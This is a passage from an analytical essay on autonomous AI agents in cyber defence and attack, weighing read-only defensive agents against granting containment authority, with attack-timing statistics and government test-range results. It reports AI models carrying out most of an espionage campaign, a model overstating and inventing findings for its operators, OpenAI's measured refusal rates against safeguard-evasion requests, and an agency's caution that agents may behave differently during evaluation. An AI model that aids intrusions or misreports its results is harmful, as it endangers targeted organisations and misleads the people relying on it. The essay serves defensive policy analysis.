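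In the 3 a.m. example, requiring a second proof of identity might have stopped the foreign login. If it didn't, segmentation might have kept the intruder from reaching the file server from the laptop. Even a barrier that only slows the intruder could make the agent's permissions irrelevant. The analyst with a read-only agent isolated the laptop at 3:45, too late to stop an intruder who needs 20 minutes to reach the server. If segmentation stretched those 20 minutes to two hours, the laptop would be isolated in time under this arrangement and all the others.

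Several barriers together can stop far more intruders than one. If three independent barriers each stop 80 per cent of intruders, the share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Real barriers are rarely independent, though, and one stolen administrator password might open all three. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends layers because they give an organisation more time to patch a flaw before an AI tool finds and exploits it, according to Osborne Clarke.

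Recent experience gives the prevention view some support. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in through basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. In November the NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to uncover and exploit. The agency's advice on attacks that use agentic tools is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. MalwareTech described AI-automated attacks as extremely rare before that advice came out, so his description may be out of date. His case for prevention doesn't depend on how rare such attacks are, because a missing patch is equally useful to human and AI attackers.

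Prevention-first and restraint are separate positions. MalwareTech, for example, is more sceptical of defensive AI than Chismon but readier to let machines act without approval. Some alerts, such as those for attempts to steal stored passwords, are seldom false. For most of these, he wants security software to disconnect the machine and lock the account immediately, which ordinary features can do without generative AI. He argues that "you can't un-ransom a network", whereas you can always reconnect a machine.

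This suggests that a company can keep its AI agent read-only and let a simple rule isolate machines when the evidence is clear, an option that the debate over agents tends to overlook. The rule works without staff, even overnight. It won't catch an intruder who logs in with a valid password and behaves much like an employee. Spotting that intruder takes judgement, so the company still has to decide how much authority to give the agent in harder cases.

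### Where prevention falls short

Patching can't protect against a flaw that has no patch yet. Jones (2026), an executive at Darktrace, writes that attackers often begin exploiting a flaw before it has an identifier or a security advisory. MalwareTech partly answers this by pointing out that an intruder who uses an unknown flaw still lands on a network the defender controls, and must take further steps there that the defender can detect. Segmentation would also still slow the intruder down. But detection only helps if a person or an automated system responds in time, so for unknown flaws it still matters whether restrictions on defensive agents slow the response.

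Known flaws may also become too numerous to fix. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which flaws emerge faster than most organisations can fix them, according to The Record. Suppose a company can test and install 50 patches a month, but 80 arrive each month. After six months, 180 are waiting. The company can fix the most dangerous flaws first, and a read-only agent could help rank them. To keep up, though, it needs more staff, fewer systems, or agents with permission to install some of the patches.

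Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because the intruder comes in as a legitimate user. Requiring a second proof of identity helps if the attacker has only a password, but it may not help if the attacker has a token, the digital pass that a service issues after a successful login. Jones argues that the boundary that matters has moved from the edge of the network to identities and tokens. Barriers between office machines do little to protect documents that a company keeps with an outside cloud provider. The right response is to cancel the stolen credentials at once, but MalwareTech says organisations often delay this for fear of disrupting the people or services that use them, the same kind of risk that Chismon raises.

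Some equipment can't be patched because its maker no longer supports it or because it has to run without interruption. Retiring it may take years. Owners can isolate a machine that does its job alone, but a hospital scanner has to stay connected to send images to doctors. Owners of such systems depend on barriers around the machine and on noticing trouble quickly.

Fixing weaknesses is also a political problem in Flake's sense. MalwareTech acknowledges that executives see it as slow, expensive and disruptive, and look for alternatives. In the British government's latest survey, 43 per cent of businesses, and 69 per cent of large ones, had experienced a breach or attack. Osborne Clarke notes that senior managers still called security a high priority, but less so than in previous years. Patches can break live systems, just as containment can. But staff can test a patch first and install it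 on a quiet Sunday, whereas they have to contain an intrusion at a time the attacker chooses. Heaton, who sells technology advice, is right that a director can approve a patching window in an afternoon and that no AI product can do it for them.

None of this conflicts with Chismon's advice that organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way" because agentic defence "will take time, effort, and research". But traditional improvements also take time, and in December the NCSC said that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

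### How can an agent earn authority it has never had?

The obvious objection to restraint is that it prevents organisations from gathering the evidence they would need to end it. Chismon says nobody has solved the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy. But if organisations never let an agent isolate a machine, they never learn how well it does so, and in ten years they could still say the evidence is lacking. His suggested starting point doesn't fully solve this problem, because an organisation could get excellent summaries of threat reports from an agent for a year and still know almost nothing about whether it would isolate the right laptop.

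But an organisation can gather much of the evidence without giving up control. A read-only agent can record what it would have done, and analysts can later check whether it would have been right. If the agent makes *n* recommendations and none is wrong, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because an agent with that error rate would get through *n* cases without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time. So 300 correct recommendations in a row would suggest an error rate below 1 per cent. At ten possible laptop isolations a week, reaching 300 would take about seven months.

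The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but attackers will try to make them different. It also assumes that analysts reach their own conclusions. If they defer to the agent, the record will show few errors even if the agent makes many. For a sample of cases, analysts should decide before they see the agent's recommendation.

Records of this kind can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted, such as whether it would have isolated a machine soon enough to stop an intruder. Exercises can help with this. MalwareTech recommends giving testers access to a workstation, as if an attack had already succeeded, and having defenders practise stopping them. A company could let its agent isolate machines freely during such an exercise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend test environments, but they caution that agents may behave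 differently during evaluation and that existing evaluations only partly capture real conditions.

At some point, an organisation can learn more only by granting the agent a little real authority. The agencies call this "graduated autonomy" and want organisations to withdraw access if the agent fails. For example, a company might first let the agent isolate ordinary office laptops outside working hours, at most five an hour, and have an analyst review each case the next morning. Success would justify more authority over laptops, but the company would need separate evidence before extending that authority to servers.

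The NCSC is trying to speed up the research. In the post, Chismon promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of the Cyber Shield project, and in October the NCSC added an AI chapter to its research problem book. Research may matter most for actions that organisations seldom take. A company that changes a network-wide firewall rule five times a year would need 60 years to collect 300 cases, so it would have to rely on test networks or keep asking a person.

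## How autonomous and how unconstrained attackers are

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, often making several requests a second.

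People still made about four to six important decisions in each operation. They decided whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. They left most of the rest to the AI. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar division of work to defenders. The attackers didn't answer to an auditor, so they presumably kept making those decisions themselves because they found it useful.

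One likely reason is that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Chismon's first premise, that an attacker's AI can usually tell whether it has succeeded, therefore needs some qualification, because an unreliable model can misreport even a clear-cut result, such as whether a stolen password works.

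The human share also limits how much faster an attack can get. Assuming each share of the work used to take the same share of the time, an operation in which people do 20 per cent of the work can run at most five times as fast as before, even if the AI does the rest instantly. At 10 per cent, the limit is ten times. But a group that keeps its human steps can still attack many more targets, because an operator who puts a tenth as much effort into each target can attack ten times as many.

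These figures come only from Anthropic's account of one campaign, and Anthropic could observe Claude's work far more directly than anything the operators did elsewhere. Anthropic later examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI to do the work, rather than in technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

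### Attack tools that anyone can download

By autumn 2026, attackers could use software to organise their attacks. An *agentic offensive framework* takes a goal from an operator, divides it into steps and carries them out, often against many targets at once. Security teams use such frameworks for authorised testing. Attackers adopted one of them, ARTEX, within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

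The effect took some time to appear. On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Then, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

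These statements conflict less than they appear to. The September article appeared just as the rise was beginning. AI-assisted attacks could also rise without an increase in attacks overall, because some criminals may just have switched tools. The size of the increase is uncertain too. The US cyber security agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, but The Hacker News points out that the agency gives no count and doesn't separate attempts from break-ins.

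The NCSC attributes the change largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than a person without them, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. CISA similarly says that the frameworks change the tempo of attacks but not the techniques.

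This supports the case for fixing weaknesses first, and the NCSC says good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. But "nothing new" may be too reassuring. Attackers could always have searched thousands of companies for a forgotten key, but it was seldom worth their time. Companies that were safe only because nobody had looked have lost that protection. The NCSC says a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

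The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malware at nine of them. That is a success rate of under 5 per cent, but the group could tolerate the failures. Microsoft said that another group, aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and that in several attacks the group gained privileged access in under three hours.

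According to The Hacker News, people chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns investigators had documented by December. That oversight must often be cursory, since nobody can carefully approve each action against 200 organisations at once. The attackers are in much the same position as the hurried reviewers The Cipher Brief's contributor describes, except that a careless approval does the attackers much less harm.

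### The European Commission and the FBI's warning

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which he declined to name. POLITICO reported that the EU's cyber security service had identified the tool as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than 10 days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026).

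Investigators had found no sign of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. Some of its digital tools were still offline on 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). The Commission had taken several services offline itself as a precaution, so its own response caused some of the disruption. Because the Commission hasn't identified the attackers, the incident is better evidence that AI attack tools are easy to get than that they ran without human direction.

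On 5 December the FBI warned of "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. The notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This wording follows an executive order, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), so it doesn't mean the FBI thinks the attackers' AI is superhuman.

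The FBI goes further than Chismon and advises organisations to automate core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and have staff review them afterwards. But it also says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside material must be unable to change system settings without human validation. A defensive agent that reads suspicious emails is such a system, and isolating a machine arguably changes its settings. The easiest way to follow both pieces of advice is to combine a read-only agent with the kind of automatic rules MalwareTech recommends.

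Britain's NCSC published an assessment of the threat up to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. It also warned in its annual review that AI-powered malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by that year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review*. The warning doesn't imply full autonomy, since a person can still choose where and when to send AI-powered malware.

### What AISI's test ranges measured

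Real attacks show what attackers have chosen to do with the models they can get. AISI tests what the strongest models could do alone by building *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model attempts an attack from beginning to end. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. According to AISI, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version did better and also solved an industrial range.

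| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
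| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to take control of the research systems. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help.

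GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's cyber range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the range. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had not expected any model to solve it until 2027.

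Twelve successes in 12 runs is an impressive result from a small sample. A model that failed one run in five would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they provide little evidence of how success would vary between companies.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security operations centre and no person or AI responding to incidents. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons. The software lacked the latest patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services.

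However, some differences between the range and a real company would help an attacker. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations have. Zorz adds that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all have improved the results. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but they could well succeed less than 100 per cent of the time against a company with competent security staff on duty at night.

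The models also formed hypotheses about the systems in front of them, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported that real attackers' agents were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. Both findings can be true, because most attackers don't have the strongest models with the safeguards switched off. But a company that prepares only for the attacks the NCSC saw in November may be unprepared once attackers can get comparable models more easily.

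The NCSC responded on the same day as AISI's announcement, urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments and reassess their resilience now. Haigh's December post contains a stronger warning than the November one about familiar weaknesses, though neither suggests that established security controls have stopped working.

### Which limits attackers face

Attackers face several practical limits, but they escape most of the obligations that make defenders cautious:

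| Limit | Does it restrain attackers? | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | Yes, because someone has to check the results | Much weaker |
| Cost | A little, mostly in large campaigns | Weaker |
| Refusals and bans by AI companies | Yes, for those who want the strongest models | Stronger at some companies, but easier to avoid |
| Need for human direction | Yes, mostly in choosing targets and goals | Weaker in tests, less clearly so in real attacks |
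| Fear of detection | Yes, especially for spies | Little change so far |
| Approval before acting | Only if they impose it on themselves | None |
| Liability for damage | Rarely, though criminals risk arrest | None |
| Duty to keep services running | No | None |

The last three duties, which constrain defenders in the ways Chismon describes, make the largest difference between the two sides. A ransomware gang has none of them, and it gets paid by disrupting its victim's services. Spies have a selfish reason to be nearly as careful as defenders, because if a spy's AI agent crashes a server, the IT team will probably investigate and might discover the spy. This fits the Irregular Warfare Initiative's point that attackers who need precision give up speed.

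State attackers may also need approval from their superiors, but they can drop that step whenever they trust the model enough. If the model then fails, they usually lose only one operation.

### What weakened in 2026

Of the constraints on AI-driven attackers, the unreliability of their models has weakened most. The security testing company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite". On a separate test of whole attacks, which require planning and recovering from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. The best models have clearly improved since the 2025 campaign,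 but an attacker who relied on GPT-6 Astra would still fail often.

The median cost of solving Zero Energy also fell by about 60 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At $168 each, 100 such runs would cost $16,800, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. Failed attempts against better-defended companies would raise the total, but cost now seems unlikely to deter attacks on any organisation with something valuable to steal.

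AI companies' restrictions have moved in both directions. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get round their safeguards and obtain forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of them and Astra 91.5 per cent, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. If an attack needed two such requests and the refusals were independent, the chance of getting both through would fall from about 17 per cent to under 1 per cent. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

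But those safeguards don't apply to attackers who use other companies' models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't ban accounts or monitor requests. In 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on AISI's internal cyber tests, and AISI found that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so even with the 2025 gap, an open model would match it between May and September 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps.

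Withdrawing a tool has limited effect for the same reason. GitHub, the site where developers share code, stopped hosting ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse. A count between June and 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. The Hacker News notes that some belong to researchers and authorised testers, but the takedown didn't stop the tool from spreading.

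Human direction is harder to judge. The models solved Zero Energy by themselves, but AISI had chosen the target and set the goal. People will probably keep choosing targets and setting goals in real attacks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The human decisions that give defenders time come partway through an attack, as they did in the 2025 campaign, and attackers can skip them more easily with a more reliable model.

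Of the limits on AI-driven attackers, detection has held up best. The NCSC describes current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. AISI's ranges provide little evidence on this point because, as AISI acknowledged, the earlier ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a read-only agent could spot much of that noise, and the attacker would then have to finish before anyone acted on the alert.

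## How long attacks take and how long defenders take to respond

Whether a defender stops an attack that triggers an alert depends on how soon someone acts on the alert and how fast the intruder moves. Security companies publish figures for both, but they measure different things. SANS, a security training organisation, cautions that each company's statistics reflect its own cases. The main figures for 2025 come from CrowdStrike (2026) and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports data-theft times from Unit 42, the company's incident-response team. IT Brew's *By the numbers* summarises Verizon's measurements of patching.

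| Measure | Result | Kind of figure | Who was counted | What the clock covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | Average; extreme | Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed | First access to movement onto another system |
| Time to data theft (Unit 42) | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter | Over 750 major incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 | Intrusion to data leaving the network |
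| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | 22 seconds | Median | Cases where one criminal group passed its access to another | First access to the other group having access |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | 14 days | Median | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated | Intruder's arrival to detection |
| Patching time (Verizon) | 43 days | Median | Flaws that attackers were already known to exploit | Needing a patch to having it |

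CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell software that detects and blocks intruders. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, sells investigations and advice, and Verizon sells managed security alongside its networks. All four benefit when customers worry about the speed of attacks, which may affect how they present their figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. CrowdStrike's February press release stated that attackers exploited 42 per cent of vulnerabilities before disclosure. The company's blog post from the same day made a much less alarming claim, that the number of vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure had risen by 42 per cent.

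### From foothold to theft

The average breakout time measured by CrowdStrike fell by about 40 per cent, from about 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025. The company describes this as a 65 per cent increase in speed.

An average breakout time can hide a lot of variation. If four intruders break out in five minutes each and a fifth takes 125, the average is 29 minutes, but a defender who needs 20 minutes is too slow to stop four of them before they break out. The average also leaves out some of the defenders' successes, because an intruder they stop on the first machine has no breakout time.

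Unit 42 measures a later stage, closer to real damage than reaching another machine. Its figure fell even more sharply, from 285 minutes to 72 in a year, but it covers only the fastest quarter of intrusions, so most victims had longer.

Breakout time is a poor measure of how fast some attacks are, because the intruder can steal data without breaking out. CrowdStrike saw one theft begin within four minutes of first access. In 2026, according to CrowdStrike (2026), a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group specialises in tricking employees by telephone and taking data from online services.

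Mandiant's 22-second figure measures how quickly one criminal group hands access to another, and it mostly reflects how criminals organise their work. Groups that specialise in breaking in used to sell their access on underground markets, and in 2022 the median hand-off took more than eight hours. Now they often install a partner's tools during the initial infection. The partner can then start at any time, so the defender may have much longer than 22 seconds before anything else happens. Mandiant advises organisations to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a serious attack and to clean up before the partner arrives. Simple automatic rules could do much of this clean-up, since the infection often involves a single machine.

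CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI. But Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant does not consider them the direct result of AI. These averages therefore describe mainly human attackers, some of whom had AI tools. They also predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026. Agents may well lower the averages further, but a low average for 2025 isn't evidence of what agents can do.

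Next year's figures may be hard to compare with these. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), CrowdStrike's August threat hunting report counted automated attacks for the first time, while earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. If CrowdStrike also starts including automated attacks in its breakout times, the average could fall without any individual attacker getting faster.

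### How long intruders go unnoticed

While criminals got faster, the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14. The main reason was a change in the mix of cases. Spies made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases where North Koreans had got jobs as remote IT workers. Spies and false employees want to stay, so they have little reason to rush. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have become worse at spotting any particular kind of intruder.

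A short dwell time isn't always good news either. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Dwell time in those cases ends when the ransom note arrives. If a gang locks a company's files after two days instead of five, dwell time falls by three days, but the company is no better off.

Across all of Mandiant's cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time. The median time to detection was nine days in those cases and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to an account of the report on longform.social. Nine days is far longer than any approval step. But Mandiant's cases are probably worse than average, because a company that isolates an infected laptop within ten minutes seldom needs to hire outside investigators.

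In the slowest attacks, a read-only agent can also fail because the records it needs no longer exist. Intrusions involving one malicious program, BRICKSTORM, lasted an average of 393 days. It hides on devices such as network appliances, which often can't run ordinary security software. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so in an average case the records of the break-in would have been gone for about ten months by the time someone noticed the intruder. Better logging would help more in these cases than giving the agent permission to act.

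### Minutes against months

Security marketing often compares a fast attack with a slow defence. An infographic from SafeBreach (2026), which sells attack simulations, contrasts a 48-minute breakout with the 77 per cent of organisations that need a week or more to deploy patches. It also cites IBM's 2025 average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Comparing 48 minutes with 241 days makes attackers look about 7,000 times as fast as defenders.

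The comparison is misleading because the two figures measure time to different points in an attack. CrowdStrike's breakout time ends when a criminal reaches another machine, which is near the start of an attack. IBM's figure ends when the victim has contained the breach, which may be months after the criminal has left with the data. IBM also averages across many kinds of breaches, including slow ones that raise the mean, while CrowdStrike's figure covers only attacks by criminals.

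Most importantly, the 241 days include the time before anyone knew about the intruder. Removing a 20-minute approval would shorten the total by less than 0.01 per cent. The way to shorten it substantially is to detect intruders sooner, which a read-only agent can help with. A useful comparison would start at the alert and measure whether containment came before the intruder's next harmful step in the same intrusion.

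Patching is also a poor match for breakout, because a week-long patching project is not a sensible response to an intruder on a laptop.

### How quickly defenders respond

Much less evidence has been published about how long defenders take once they have an alert. Kohgadai's survey found that most teams using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but the percentage alone doesn't show how long investigations still took. IBM credits extensive use of AI and automation with saving $1.9 million per breach, according to SafeBreach's infographic. Some of that saving may come from faster containment, and some may arise because organisations that can afford extensive automation tend to have better security in other ways.

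No one appears to publish approval time separately, whether for days, nights or weekends. This is a serious gap because the argument over read-only agents is largely about that step. A company could measure its own approval time by recording when each alert arrived, when the agent recommended action, when a person approved it and when the machine went offline. Most ticketing systems already record some of these times.

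The best evidence on timing is still Sophos's finding that attackers launch 88 per cent of ransomware outside working hours. Attackers who chose their moment at random would still do so 76 per cent of the time, because 128 of the week's 168 hours fall outside a 40-hour working week. The finding also concerns only when attackers start locking files. They may have broken in earlier, during working hours, when an analyst could have stopped them.

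Even so, a company that can respond only during working hours cannot respond quickly for three-quarters of the week. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, did so over a weekend.

### Approval against a 30-minute breakout

The times in the following illustration are invented, except for the breakout time, which is CrowdStrike's average rounded up to 30 minutes. A company has a read-only agent, an analyst on duty during the day and nobody on call at night.

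| Step | Read-only agent, day | Read-only agent, night | Agent with authority to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Triage by AI | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Approval | 20 minutes | 240 minutes | None |
| Isolating the machine | 5 minutes, by hand | 5 minutes, by hand | 1 minute |
| Total | 32 minutes | 252 minutes | 8 minutes |

The company responds two minutes too late to stop the intruder during the day and 3 hours and 42 minutes too late at night. An agent authorized to contain the intrusion would have 22 minutes to spare at any hour.

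A smaller change would fix the daytime failure. If the agent prepares the isolation and carries it out as soon as the analyst approves, the last step takes one minute instead of five and the total falls to 28 minutes. The company then contains the intruder in time, and a person still approves every action. At night, the same change leaves a total of 248 minutes, which is still too long. Hiring a night analyst would be enough only if the company also made this change.

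The example can be generalised. Let *d* be the time to detect the intruder, *t* the time for triage, *p* the time for approval, *m* the time to isolate a machine by hand and *a* the time the agent needs to isolate it. Authority to contain then changes the outcome only if the breakout time *b* falls in this range:

d + t + a < b < d + t + p + m

With the numbers above, giving the agent authority to act changes the outcome only if the intruder takes between 8 and 32 minutes to break out by day, or between 8 and 252 minutes at night. The read-only arrangement is fast enough to stop a slower intruder, and even an agent with authority is too slow to stop a faster one. It would be too slow for the 27-second breakout that is CrowdStrike's record, because the company in the example takes five minutes to notice anything. Only prevention, or a control that blocks the movement itself, would stop such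 an intruder from breaking out.

At night, the range is wide enough to include the lengths of many real attacks. A 252-minute response would have been too slow to stop the group that, according to Microsoft, used ARTEX to gain privileged access in under three hours. But it would have finished about an hour before GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest complete run on AISI's Zero Energy network, provided the defenders noticed the model within five minutes.

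Slower detection shifts the range of breakout times in which the agent's authority matters, but doesn't widen it. If the company takes an hour to notice the intruder, authority makes a difference at night only when breakout takes between 63 and 307 minutes. An intruder who breaks out in 30 minutes has already moved on by the time the company notices, whatever permissions the agent has.

If detection takes ten days, or 14,400 minutes, which isn't unusual in Mandiant's cases, the read-only agent leads to containment after 14,427 minutes by day and 14,647 at night. The agent with authority contains the intruder after 14,403. Approval accounts for 1.6 per cent of the total even at night. The intruder broke out more than nine days before containment, so approval time no longer affects the outcome.

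An exception is an intruder who might stay quiet for ten days and get noticed only after starting to lock files. Once the locking starts, the company may lose more files with each minute of delay, so the damage depends on how quickly it detects this step, even if it missed the original break-in.

A read-only limit therefore does the most harm when detection is fast, the attack is fast and no one is on duty. Companies with poor detection would gain little from autonomous containment, even though they may feel most exposed. The companies that would gain most already detect intruders within minutes, but they are also the most likely to have someone on duty at night.

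### What the Zero Day Clock measures

Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the Zero Day Clock, the best-known measure of time to exploit. The clock's many signatories include Adkins, Evron and Schneier, who wrote the 2025 essay on autonomous hacking, and Halvar Flake, whose maxim Chismon borrowed.

The Clock starts when the US government's vulnerability database publishes a flaw, and it stops at the first confirmed sign that attackers have used it. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives these results, grouped by the year in each flaw's official identifier:

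| Year | Exploited by the day of publication | Median, days | Mean, days | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% | 771 | 830 | 273 |
| 2021 | 31% | 68 | 304 | 486 |
| 2023 | 42% | 5.3 | 127 | 505 |
| 2024 | 48% | 0.5 | 53 | 620 |
| 2025 | 54% | 0.0 | 21 | 483 |
| 2026, to May | 68% | 0.0 | 2.4 | 44 |

The means exclude the highest and lowest 5 per cent of values. The fall is large, but the Clock counts only flaws with confirmed exploitation, which are about 1.5 per cent of those published since 2018, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. A median of zero therefore doesn't mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw on the day it is published.

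The recent figures are also biased low because there hasn't been time for late exploitation to show up. If a flaw published in April 2026 is exploited two years later, it will enter the data then and raise the 2026 average. Late cases from 2018 have already had eight years to appear. The Clock's list of limitations includes this bias.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also points out that hardly anyone systematically recorded exploitation in 2018. CISA launched its list of known exploited vulnerabilities only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers first used in 2018 could easily have a much later date. Early intervals may therefore be too long, while recent ones are too short, and both errors exaggerate the fall. Jericho works on VulnDB, a rival commercial database that lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, whereas he found 320 on the Clock. He also complained that the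 Clock did not distinguish the release of exploit code from actual attacks. The current method counts only flaws with a confirmed attack, but 19 per cent of the dates still come from exploit code.

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), who work at Luxembourg's national incident-response centre, examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded exploitation date to find where such dates come from. For about two-thirds of the flaws, the date was when a catalogue had listed the flaw. More than a quarter of all the dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a large backlog, so the attacks had begun earlier, often by years. In a first version of their analysis, 40 per cent of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code.

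Excluding the backlog days, they found a median of 298 days from disclosure to exploitation among the 2,389 flaws exploited after disclosure. Another 69 had evidence of exploitation before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days. These results differ greatly from the Clock's median of zero days for 2025, partly because they include old flaws and partly because catalogues list flaws late. Neither the 298-day median nor the Clock's reliably estimates how long owners of affected systems have before a newly disclosed flaw is exploited.

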